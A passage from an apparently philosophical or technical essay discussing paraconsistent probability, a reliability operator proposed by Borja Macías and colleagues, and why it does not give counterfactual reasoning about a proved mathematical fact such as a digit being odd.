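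Earlier work developed probabilities with these four parts. Borja Macías and colleagues add an operator that marks the information about a sentence as reliable. Classical logic then applies to that sentence, so it is either true or false but not both, and everything follows from it together with its negation. An agent can mark the information as reliable without knowing whether the sentence is true. Their main example is a mathematical conjecture, because it stays settled once someone has proved or refuted it. They say the operator captures an "inertia of information", meaning the agent's unwillingness to revise its opinion.

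The tolerance for contradictions therefore disappears once an agent has proved the digit odd and marked that result as reliable. Its credence in "not odd" is then 0, so any credence conditional on "not odd" is again 0 divided by 0. Borja Macías and colleagues also adapt Jeffrey's method for learning from uncertain evidence, but rescaling a weight of 0 leaves it at 0.

The agent could leave the digit unmarked. If it then supposed that the digit was not odd while keeping its proof that the digit was odd, it would be considering a state in which it had evidence for both claims. Such a state can sensibly represent conflicting reports about the actual digit, but the teacher was talking about a case in which the digit was even and not odd. Paraconsistent probability can keep an agent's other beliefs stable when its information conflicts, but to get counterfactuals from it, we would still need a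 rule for what else changes when the digit does.
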